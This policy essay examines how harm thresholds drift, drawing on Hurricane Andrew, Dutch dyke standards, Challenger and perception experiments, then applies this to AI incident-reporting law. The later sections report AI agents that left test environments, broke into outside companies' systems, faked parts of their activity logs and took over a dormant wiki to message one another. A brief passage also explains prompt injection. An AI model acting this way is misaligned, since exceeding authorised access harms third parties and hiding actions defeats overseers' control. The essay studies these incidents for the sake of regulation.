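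The jump from $4.2 billion to $15.5 billion was large but plausible. With the exponent of 0.97 given earlier for American insured catastrophes, the next record after $4.2 billion had about a 28 per cent chance of reaching at least $15.5 billion and about a 61 per cent chance of exceeding the supposed $7 billion maximum. Insurers could not have done this exact calculation in 1991, because the exponent comes from later data that include Andrew, but they could have seen that a ceiling less than twice the existing record was low.

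Lecomte and Gahagan count nine insurers that became insolvent as a direct result of Hurricane Andrew, and a tenth that failed when it had to help pay the others' claims. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) gives counts of 11 and, for 1992 and 1993 together, 16. The nine had combined capital of only about $43 million, and the insolvent companies left more than $400 million in unpaid claims. Most had already been losing money, so misjudging hurricanes was not their only problem, but stronger companies misjudged them too. Allstate, the country's second-largest home insurer, paid out $500 million more than it had earned in Florida in 53 years, according to the IPCC's *Natural Catastrophes and Insurer Solvency*.

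After Hurricane Andrew, insurers widely adopted simulation models, and Florida created a public fund to share hurricane losses. Clark warned in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (1992) against dismissing the storm as a freak, since worse ones were plausible. By 2016 the models were making insurers complacent, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Are Insurers Prepared for Hurricane Andrew II*, because insurers relied too comfortably on a single figure for their probable maximum loss. An identical storm today would cost insurers $70 billion to $100 billion, according to Insurance Journal, and one that hit Miami directly would cost them more than $200 billion.

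### The Lucretius problem

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, calls this mistake the *Lucretius problem* in *Antifragile* (2012), after the Roman poet who wrote that a fool believes the tallest mountain is the tallest one he has seen. Taleb uses Fukushima as an example and adds that the worst event on record exceeded every earlier one when it happened, so a future event could exceed it too.

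The description fits Fukushima and Andrew better than Challenger. NASA's own documents listed loss of the crew as the consequence of a failed joint, so its managers knew that something worse could happen, but they mistakenly counted each near miss as a success. In all three cases, though, the organisation based its limit on something it had come through safely. The 1960 tsunami came before the Fukushima plant existed, insurers as a whole had absorbed Hugo's losses, and every shuttle with burned O-rings had landed.

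A regulator could use a worst-so-far threshold for AI harm without treating past experience as the limit. It could set the threshold at 200 deaths while expecting accidents that kill thousands. The danger is that it also plans its staffing and emergency response for only 200 deaths.

### Dutch dykes after 1953

A record can also make a standard stricter. On 31 January 1953, a storm flooded the south-west of the Netherlands overnight and killed 1,836 people. At the Hook of Holland the sea rose to 3.85 metres above the national reference level, the highest measured there. Dutch engineers had generally built dykes to the highest known water level plus a margin. After the flood, the government's Delta Committee instead estimated how often the sea would reach levels nobody had yet seen. It set the standard for the Hook of Holland at 5 metres, a level it expected the sea to exceed once in 10,000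 years, or a 1 per cent chance in a century.

The mathematician David van Dantzig worked out for the committee how high a dyke should be. In a simplified version of his calculation, raising a dyke by *X* metres has a total cost of

*kX* + *p*₀*V*e^(−*αX*)/*δ*

The first term is the cost of building, at *k* per metre. The second is the expected cost of all future floods, where *p*₀ is the yearly chance of a flood with the present dyke, *V* is the damage from one flood, *α* measures how quickly the chance falls as the dyke rises, and *δ* is the discount rate. The total is lowest when the last centimetre of dyke costs as much as the flood damage it is expected to prevent, which gives

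*X* = (1/*α*) ln(*αp*₀*V*/*δk*)

The 1953 flood affects this formula only as one of the measurements used to estimate *p*₀ and *α*. If the property behind the dyke doubles in value, the best height rises by ln 2/*α*, or about 23 centimetres if *α* is roughly 3 per metre, as it was at the Hook of Holland. The standard therefore becomes stricter as the value at risk grows, unlike a threshold set at the worst loss so far, which loosens with each new record loss.

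The Dutch succeeded because they used the new record to estimate the chance of a worse flood, and later wrote the resulting standards into law. They revised those standards in 2017 so that by 2050 nobody behind a dyke should face a yearly risk above 1 in 100,000 of dying in a flood. The disaster alone does not explain their success, since NASA, Florida and Japan also tightened their rules after disasters. Nor had the Dutch been unusually alert beforehand, despite years of warnings from the engineer Johan van Veen that the dykes were too low.

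They also had two advantages that AI regulators lack. They had decades of measurements of a sea that changes slowly, and the public authorities that paid for dykes were also accountable for floods. Even so, estimating a 10,000-year flood level from decades of data is a long extrapolation.

### Are AI developers repeating NASA's mistake?

The security researcher Johann Rehberger thinks AI companies are normalising deviance (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*). He is concerned about systems that let a language model take consequential actions even though its output may be wrong or influenced by an attacker. In a *prompt injection*, for example, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies become less careful or remove human checks, and they mistake the absence of a successful attack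 for security.

Feynman criticised the inference that a risk is acceptable because earlier shuttle flights survived it. That inference is even weaker when there is an adversary. Unlike the hot gas that eroded the shuttle's booster seals, an attacker can study an AI agent for months, look for its weakest point, and wait to strike until the agent has access to a bank account.

AI companies have far more experience than NASA's 24 flights. If an agent completes a million tasks without causing harm, a standard calculation gives 95 per cent confidence that the true rate of harm is below about 3 in a million tasks. That limit would still allow about 3,000 harmful events in a billion tasks. The calculation also assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones, which stops being true when somebody invents a new attack.

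The word "deviance" fits AI less well than the shuttle. The shuttle's designers had specified that the O-rings should not burn, so any burn departed from the standard. Nobody promised that language models would never make mistakes, so a company that accepts some errors has not necessarily abandoned a standard. The analogy is strongest where a company recommends a safeguard in its own security advice, such as human approval for risky actions, but makes it easy to skip in its product. Comparing each new model only with the previous one is also close to what NASA did with O-ring erosion.

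Willison wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused serious economic harm. The events of 2026 partly answer that question for AI security more generally. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face intrusion, whereas NASA never grounded the shuttle over O-ring damage before 1986. But that intrusion had already harmed another company, so a closer parallel to a scorched O-ring is an agent that obeys a hidden instruction and happens to do no damage. Companies' responses to such cases would test Rehberger's claim better, but outsiders rarely see such cases.

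## Experiments on how people judge harm as it becomes more common

NASA's managers drifted as a group, under pressure to keep launching. Psychologists have tested whether one person's judgement can drift without such pressure, just because of what that person has seen recently. Their results matter more for a threshold that relies on a word such as "serious", which somebody has to interpret, than for a threshold of 50 deaths, where officials mostly have to count. None of the experiments below used AI incidents, so applying the results to AI is an inference.

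### Blue dots and threatening faces

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments with Harvard students. In the first, each student saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, and judged whether each was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. For half the students, the share of dots from the blue end fell from 50 to 6 per cent. As blue dots became rare, these students began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The share stayed at 50 per cent for the other students, and their judgments did not change.

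| What students judged | Students analysed | Share of clear examples | Effect on the category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the dot blue? | 21 | Fell from 50% to 6% | Widened |
| The same, with a warning that blue dots would become rarer | 39 | Fell from 50% to 6% | Widened |
| The same, with instructions to be consistent, and for some a chance of $10 | 91 | Fell from 50% to 6% | Widened |
| The same, with a sudden fall for some | 37 | Fell from 50% to 6% | Widened |
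| Is the dot blue? | 22 | Rose from 6% to 50% | Narrowed |
| Is the face threatening? | 48 | Fell from 50% to 6% | Widened |
| Should a research proposal go ahead? | 84 | Unethical ones fell from 33% to 4% | More rejections of borderline proposals |

The fifth experiment was the only one in which examples became more common, which is the direction that matters if AI harm is growing. Once half the dots were blue, students were less likely to call a borderline dot blue than when blue dots were rare. By analogy, an official who reads more and more reports of grave AI incidents might stop counting borderline ones as serious.

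This is thin evidence for such a large conclusion. Only about half of the 22 students saw examples become more common, and they were judging colours. Levari and colleagues measured the effect with a regression coefficient that has no everyday unit. It was 12.5 (95 per cent confidence interval 8.9 to 16.1) in the first experiment, where examples became rarer, and 8.1 in the opposite direction (4.1 to 12.3) in the fifth, where they became more common. The effect may therefore be weaker when examples become more common, but the intervals overlap. The experiments with faces and research proposals, which are closer to judgements of harm, tested only what happens when examples become rarer.

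The experiments also changed the share of blue dots while keeping the pace of the dots the same. If doubling AI use doubles both minor and grave incidents, the share of grave incidents stays the same, and these results give no reason to expect drift. If a database grows mainly through the addition of minor incidents, the share of grave ones falls, and officials might start to call more incidents serious.

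PsyPost's *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin* (2022) describes an experiment by Devine and colleagues in which women saw a series of bodies. As thin bodies became steadily more common, the women became more likely than a control group to judge average-sized bodies overweight. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), point out that later work found the effect in judgements of women's bodies but not men's. They suggest that the effect may therefore depend on social expectations as well as on frequency.

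### Feedback can reverse the effect

Airport screeners and radiologists tend to miss more guns and tumours when these are rare, which is the opposite of the error Levari's students made. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback is a likely reason for the difference. They tested 60 people online and analysed data from 51, each of whom judged 600 dots with feedback on every answer and 600 without. In both parts, the share of blue dots dropped from 50 to 10 per cent. People widened the category of blue when they got no feedback, as in the original experiments, but narrowed it when they did.

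Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they are rarely answering "blue" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become stricter. In a pilot, the effect was about 0.6 standard deviations without feedback and 1.2 with it. A second experiment, in which 48 people judged rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results, except that without feedback the category widened only among people who did the no-feedback part first.

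This is good support for the original finding about colours, although one of the original researchers took part. In March 2026, FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, was still seeking people to repeat the 2018 experiments with new data.

Feedback could also reverse the drift when harm becomes more common. In another study by Jeremy Wolfe, a co-author of the 2021 paper, people who had just judged a series with many targets and received feedback were more willing to report a target in the next series. Regulators get feedback on only some of their decisions. If they dismiss an incident as minor and the same fault later kills somebody, they will probably find out, but most dismissed incidents never come up again.

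### How past death tolls affect the next one

Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara proposed in 2009 that people judge a death toll by its rank among the tolls they remember. A disaster that killed 100 people seems enormous to someone who has mostly heard of smaller ones, but modest to someone used to hearing of thousands of deaths. Small disasters are much more common than large ones, so most remembered tolls are small. An increase from 10 to 20 deaths therefore changes a toll's rank a great deal, while an increase from 1,000 to 1,010 barely changes it.

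Olivola and Sagara changed the mix of deadly events that participants saw, and this altered the risks participants were willing to take with lives. They also surveyed people in four countries and found that sensitivity to additional deaths faded faster in Japan and the United States than in India and Indonesia, where large disasters are more common (Olivola, British Academy Review, 2010). The experiment is stronger evidence than the survey because the four countries differ in many other ways.

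Allen Parducci's older range–frequency theory says that people also consider where an event falls between the mildest and the worst they know. Suppose seven AI accidents have killed 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 12 people. The accident with 12 deaths scores 1 on both rank and position in the range. Then another accident kills 40. The older accident's rank score falls only to 0.86, since it is still worse than six of the other seven, but its position in the range falls to (12 − 2)/(40 − 2), or 0.26. If people give the two measures equal weight, its apparent severity drops from 1 to 0.56.

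A worst-so-far threshold makes a rule of an extreme version of this comparison, because it uses only the top of the range. Albrecht and Spektor cite an experiment by Levari as evidence that range plays a role. When he extended the range of the category that was becoming rare, the category widened less than usual or not at all.

It is unclear which events people would compare an AI accident with. An accident that kills 12 people might shock someone who compares it only with earlier AI accidents, but not someone who compares it with plane crashes. The second person's judgement would change little as AI accidents became more common.

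Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the value of human life*, came closer to asking people to set a harm threshold. In one of their studies, participants said how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve a fixed amount of funding. The median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000, about eleven times as many, for one that killed 290,000. Anyone who sets the level for "serious" AI harm after a bad decade may likewise set it too high.

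Language about death shows a similar pattern. In *The More Who Die, the Less We Care*, Bhatia, Walasek and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 mentions of death in news articles and social media posts, and found that the language was less negative and less intense where more people had died. This may partly reflect the drier style of reports on wars and epidemics.

### Shifting baseline syndrome

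In a short 1995 essay, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation in his field treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses from there. Stocks can then decline for a century while every generation sees only a moderate loss. Pauly called this *shifting baseline syndrome*. He supported the idea with anecdotes and argument but did not test it.

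Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested the idea in 2005 by interviewing 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the youngest. Old fishers also reported catching up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best days as young ones did. These answers depend on memory, and old fishers may exaggerate, but nobody disputes that the fish declined.

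In 2009, Papworth and colleagues distinguished two causes of shifting baselines: *generational amnesia*, in which younger people never learn what earlier conditions were like, and *personal amnesia*, in which people forget what they experienced. They reported signs of both in how residents of an English village remembered local birds. They also insisted that a researcher must first show that conditions changed, because otherwise a difference between old and young people's accounts does not prove amnesia.

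In an office that deals with AI incidents, a "generation" could be very short. Someone who joins in 2029 may never have known a time when AI agents did not break into other companies' computers. Written records can prevent generational amnesia, but only if new staff consult them.

### How fast unusual weather becomes normal

The largest study of this kind of drift, which measured it in years, is *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019). The researchers collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from people in the continental United States, written between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the posts about weather in each county each week and compared the counts with local temperatures since 1981. Some places and seasons had warmed much more than others, so the researchers could test whether people who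 had already lived through unusual temperatures commented on them less.

In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3°C colder than the 1981–1990 average at first prompted extra comment, but stopped doing so after more than five years of similar cold. Unusual heat in humid places lost its novelty even faster, though that estimate is less precise. The cold data suggest that people base their sense of normal weather on the period two to eight years earlier, giving most weight to years two to four.

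Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of posts that did not mention weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, and the effect had not faded after five to ten years. The weather apparently still worsened people's mood even though they had stopped remarking on it. *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users* notes that suicide rates and emergency department visits also show no sign of adaptation to rising temperatures. For AI, this is a reason not to treat a fall in complaints or news coverage as evidence that people are suffering less.

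A baseline that lags by a few years hides linear growth better than exponential growth. Suppose deaths from AI rise by 10 a year and people compare each year with the average from two to eight years before. That average is always 50 deaths below the current figure. When deaths reach 100 a year, the current figure is twice the baseline, but when they reach 1,000 it is only 5 per cent higher. If deaths instead grow by 50 per cent a year, the current figure is always about 5.6 times the baseline, so the increase should remain obvious unless people get used to the growth itself.

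Twitter users are not typical of the public, and people may stop posting about something even though they still think it is serious. Weather also differs from accidents because everyone in a county experiences it every day.

People may still notice record-breaking weather even as they stop noticing ordinary extremes. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* analyses 1,605 survey responses about the weather of 2022. People who had experienced more record-breaking hot days rated daytime heat as worse than in earlier years, even after adjustment for other weather, politics and demographics. The effect was small, at about 0.08 points on a five-point scale for every ten additional record days. Still, it gives some support to a threshold based on records, because it suggests that people notice when a record is broken.

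### Near misses

In the first study of Dillon and Tinsley's *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), participants rated a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. NASA employees and contractors made the same mistake as students, although the Rogers Commission had criticised NASA in 1986 for similar reasoning about the O-rings on Challenger.

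In further studies, people who had heard about near misses chose riskier options than people who had not. They felt safer, but did not necessarily think failure was less likely. A form that records only staff's probability estimates could miss this change in how safe they feel.

The effect depends on how people interpret the event. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and less when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. On PreventionWeb, the researchers call the first kind "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". The false report about a Chinese ship's cargo fits either description, because officials caught the error in time but aircraft had reportedly already taken off.

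People seem to interpret a near miss more cautiously when it involves visible damage. In a hurricane experiment in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), people who learned of an earlier near miss with no damage were less likely to protect themselves than people who had no information about near misses. Learning of a near miss with obvious damage did not have this effect. The choices were mostly hypothetical, and people might behave differently if their own houses were at stake.

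### Alarm fatigue

This evidence suggests that people can become too tolerant of harm. But research on alarms suggests that a fixed threshold could produce so many warnings that people ignore them.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task, interrupted by alarms that were genuine 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. About nine in ten students responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which they were genuine. Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes and found that they killed 12 to 29 per cent more people than otherwise expected where false alarms had been one standard deviation more common.

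But these are studies of false alarms. If people match their response rate to the share of warnings that prove true, they should respond to all fifty incidents when all fifty are genuine.

The closest evidence on frequent true warnings comes from hospitals and clinics, where doctors override most of the warnings on their screens. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in New York and found that they were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same appointment. If that fall compounds, a clinician who gets five reminders is about a quarter as likely to accept each one as a clinician who gets one (0.7⁴ = 0.24). Many of the reminders repeated advice the clinician had already seen, but most were not false in the way a tornado warning can be.

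Two further results from the same study weaken the case for a higher threshold. Clinicians accepted fewer reminders when the reminders were repeated, but workload alone did not reduce acceptance. They also did not become less responsive to a newly introduced reminder over time. An authority that received fifty reports about the same fault might therefore gain more by combining them than by raising the level of harm that counts. The clinicians also had to deal with each reminder during an appointment, whereas an incident office can put a report aside until the next day.

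### Concepts of harm that have widened

Some concepts of harm have broadened over several decades. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam called this *concept creep* and described it in six concepts: abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. They had spread "vertically" to milder cases and "horizontally" to new kinds of case. Bullying, for example, once meant repeated aggression among children, but now often includes online messages and the behaviour of managers.

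Haslam's examples show that societies do not always become more tolerant of harm. They may also fit Levari and colleagues' prediction that a category will widen as clear examples become rare, because many kinds of violence did become rarer in rich countries over the same period. But Haslam's evidence is historical, and greater wealth, activism and changes in the law could have widened the concepts even if harm had not fallen.

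The pattern is not universal either. Baes and colleagues (2023) found that, since 1970, psychologists had increasingly used the word "trauma" alongside less severe words. Xiao and colleagues (2023) expected the same of "anxiety" and "depression" but found that both had increasingly appeared alongside more severe words.

With AI, the public might come to recognise new harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, while growing used to familiar ones, such as deepfake fraud. A count of "serious" incidents based on people's judgement could then stay level while the kinds of incident it included changed completely.

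### Trained staff with written criteria

Most of these experiments tested students or members of the public, who had no written definition to apply. In Levari and colleagues' third experiment, telling students to be consistent did not stop the drift, but the researchers did not tell them which shades counted as blue. An official deciding whether a patient was admitted to hospital faces a much clearer question.

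In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, mostly laboratory technologists, to spot abnormal white blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. The task was close to the professionals' own work. The share of abnormal cells fell from 50 to 20 per cent. With feedback, both groups became stricter about what they called abnormal, but the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly.

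Training therefore seems to reduce the drift but not remove it. With feedback, professionals who examined more than 1,000 blood samples a year still changed their standard, as did those who examined fewer than 500. The result without feedback is encouraging for incident offices, but 21 people are too few to rule out a modest drift, and the researchers did not test a rise in prevalence.

Professionals who apply a legal standard can also be inconsistent. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found that American asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had approved the previous one. The effect on any one decision is small, but it could cause many people to lose their cases. The judges seem to have been reacting to their own recent decisions, and an official who has just called three incidents serious might likewise hesitate to call a fourth one serious.

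If the public grows used to AI harm, fewer people may complain and legislators may lose interest, even if officials apply the definition perfectly. If officials' own standards drift, they will treat similar incidents differently from year to year, and outsiders may not be able to tell. Clear written criteria can reduce drift among officials, but not among the public.

### A test with AI incidents

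An experiment could separate these explanations fairly cheaply. Researchers would write several hundred short incident reports, and a separate panel would rate the severity of each. Participants would then work as incident officers for eight weeks, deciding which reports were serious and which to investigate. The table shows four possible groups and what each theory predicts.

| Group | Reports a week | Share of grave incidents | If people judge by comparison | If frequent true alarms tire people |
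| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable | 20 | 10% | No change | No change |
| Rising share | 20 | Rises from 10% to 50% | Call fewer borderline incidents serious | Investigate less |
| Rising number | Rises from 20 to 100 | 10% | No change | Investigate less |
| One extreme event | 20 | 10%, plus one far worse accident | Call fewer borderline incidents serious | No change |

The second and third groups would both end up with ten grave incidents a week, so any difference between them would come from the share of grave incidents or from the extra minor reports. Everyone would judge 20 borderline incidents in the first week and 20 similar ones in the last. Half of each group would be given only the word "serious", and the other half a written definition based on facts such as deaths and hospital admissions. If the definition works, the judgments of the people using it should drift less.

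Suppose the proportion of borderline incidents that a person calls serious changes over the eight weeks, and that this change has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across people. Researchers would then need about 100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference in average change between two groups. Testing four groups under each of two kinds of instructions would require about 800 participants.

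Trained staff are harder to recruit. With 20 officials in each of two groups, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 22 points or more, so a finding of "no significant drift" would not rule out a smaller one. Several countries could pool their staff to detect smaller differences.

A second experiment could compare fixed and record-based thresholds. Everyone would see reports of the same 200 incidents, but one group would get an alert whenever an incident passed a fixed threshold, perhaps 40 times, and the other only when an incident set a record, about six times on average. The last incident would be the deadliest, so it would trigger an alert for both groups. If the second group investigated it more thoroughly, that would be the first direct evidence that rarer alerts preserve attention to AI harm. Researchers would have to weigh that benefit against the dozens of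 serious incidents that the second group got no alert for.

Authorities could also test their own staff by adding old cases, with the names and dates changed, to the normal flow of reports. European regulators have a good opportunity to do this because the rules for the first high-risk systems apply only from December 2027. Until then, officials can classify a set of test cases before large numbers of real reports affect their judgement.

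## Testing the definitions on real AI incidents

One way to test a definition of serious harm is to apply it to past incidents. For each incident, someone has to determine whether the definition covers it, what evidence supports that answer, and when the evidence became available. Timing matters because if nobody can apply a definition until investigators publish their findings, a regulator can't use it to decide whom to warn in the first week.

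### Ten incidents and eight criteria

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on ten incidents. They first built their own framework from AI laws and from reporting rules in fields such as public health and finance. Its eight criteria form a flowchart that sorts incidents by whether they need an international response. The outcomes are "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer help) and "discard".

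Assessors using the flowchart first discard any incident that AI did not help to cause, or that existing law excludes, such as military use. Three kinds of event then escalate at once, even if nobody has been hurt: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights, and loss of the developer's control. Assessors group the remaining incidents that share a root cause and rate their severity together on a five-level scale. An incident or group escalates if it is rated level 4 or above and spreads across borders. Irreversible harm has a separate test, and a near miss leads to an alert if it reveals a fault that other systems may share.

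| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Espionage campaign by a Chinese-linked group using Claude | Escalate | Met a condition for immediate escalation |
| Sexualised images made with Grok | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
| Fake news campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Grouped, cross-border and irreversible |
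| Russian-linked websites that planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | Grouped, cross-border and irreversible |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| AI agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Wider risk, without severe harm |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Military use |
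| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the harm |

The test produced five escalations, two alerts and three discards. These results do not give a detection rate, because Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents, designed the framework and judged the results themselves, with no independent answers to compare with their own. They acknowledge that other assessors might have decided some cases differently.

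The ratings of the Grok images and the psychological harm depended heavily on judgement. Neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both reached level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to combine these. The researchers escalated both anyway because they judged the combined harm to be severe. An assessor who applied only the numerical descriptions could have left both below the threshold.

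Gomez and colleagues considered 27 possible criteria and rejected novelty, reasoning that being unprecedented does not by itself justify escalation. Under their rule for grouping incidents, a group becomes more likely to be escalated when a second and third incident share a cause with the first. Under a worst-so-far threshold, those repeats would count only if they did more harm.

### Four ways to miss an incident

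The ten cases led the researchers to four features of current rules that cause authorities to miss incidents.

Most rules require a report only after harm is confirmed. If a model helps somebody with a biological weapon, its developer may see the conversation but not what the person does next, so it knows about the danger but not whether the legal threshold has been crossed. The authorities who might see the harm don't know about the conversation. Gomez and colleagues would require a report before any harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. The World Health Organization already requires countries to report a single case of smallpox under a similar rule.

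Rules also tend to treat each incident separately, although the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to combine computer failures that have the same root cause. Treating incidents separately could miss AI harms like the espionage campaign, in which the attackers divided their work into tasks that each looked harmless. Tech Policy Press argues that the campaign would not clearly be reportable under the Commission's draft guidance, because the harm came from many tasks together.

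A third weakness is that developers cannot easily test whether an incident meets the definition. A company cannot measure "serious harm to a person's health" from its own data. The Commission's draft offers hospital admission as a sign of serious harm, but a chatbot company rarely learns that a user is in hospital. The American thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are much clearer, but they leave out a wide range of smaller harms. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a data breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but meets neither threshold. DORA's thresholds are measurable and much lower, and include more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption and more than €100,000 in losses.

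Finally, rules written for events work poorly for ongoing harm. Distress among chatbot users has no start date and occurs in many countries at once, so it would always meet the framework's cross-border tests. A permanent alert would be useless, but without an alert nobody has to respond. Gomez and colleagues propose watching for abnormal changes in the rate of harm instead.

### The break-ins of 2026

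The study assessed the rules as they stood in April 2026. New test cases came that summer, when AI agents entered the computer systems of organisations they had no connection to.

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the breach came from its own agents, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, and on a powerful unreleased model. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability in a closed environment, but they left it and entered Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*.

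Anthropic disclosed similar cases at the end of July. One of its recent models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). By September, Anthropic had counted four incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation when they were connected to the internet. In August, CNN reported that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing.

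Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a security test, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Fischer and Presta also describe an OpenAI agent's breach of a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government, did so by emailing a general public inbox, and later apologised.

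In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts on it, mostly to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, and nobody has shown that it caused measurable harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

None of these cases is known to have injured anyone, and Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks did not expose personal data. There may be many more like them, since Axios has reported tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents, most not known to have caused harm.

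### Why California did not require a report

No U.S. federal law clearly requires companies to report such break-ins, so the main test was California's SB 53. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to state officials, the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the law's reporting threshold.

In July, Arnold and Llerena examined the law's four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, and no harm of those kinds had occurred. That left the clause on deception, which has three parts.

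The definition requires the model to have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. In July this was unclear, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. On 26 August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation. According to Mission Local, it found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That is much stronger evidence of deception than Arnold and Llerena had.

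The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. Arnold and Llerena thought the incident arguably met this condition, because OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack a practice target and had not planned for an attack on a real company.

The hardest condition to meet is that the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so a lawyer has to argue that a break-in at one company shows the possibility of 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. METR's findings support that argument but don't prove it.

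Arnold and Llerena object that, under the law, a company must know whether an incident involved deception and raised the risk of catastrophe before it has to report it, even though reports are meant to help the government find this out. Even a mandatory report has to include little more than a date and a short summary.

The wording could also make later incidents less likely to qualify for reporting than the first. In July, the Hugging Face intrusion showed the public that frontier models could break into a real company without instructions. This was widely known by the time Google confirmed its case in September. Google's lawyers could argue that the Gemini break-ins demonstrated no *increase* in risk, because people had already revised their estimates after July. The clause would then work much like a worst-so-far threshold, even though it never mentions past incidents. A court could avoid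 this by comparing the risk with what the developer had believed when it released or tested the model.

San Francisco Public Press reported in 2025 that California's legislators had narrowed a duty to report hacking to cases with physical harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, told Mission Local that he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had opposed both bills, but in August, after the hack, it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026).

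### Did EU law require one?

OpenAI notified the European Commission's AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion. On 31 July, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, and by 26 August the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

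In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said these requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The AI Office had judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient. The requests are the only formal steps publicly known so far, though Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the matter as an investigation.

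Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion, partly because they disagree about whether the AI Act applies to a model under test. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI had never released the model chiefly responsible, so Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the case probably falls outside the reporting rules. He regards this as a structural gap, because companies run their most demanding tests before release.

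One reply to Küsters is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues more broadly that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. OpenAI's position is also weaker because some of the agents ran on Sol rather than the unreleased model.

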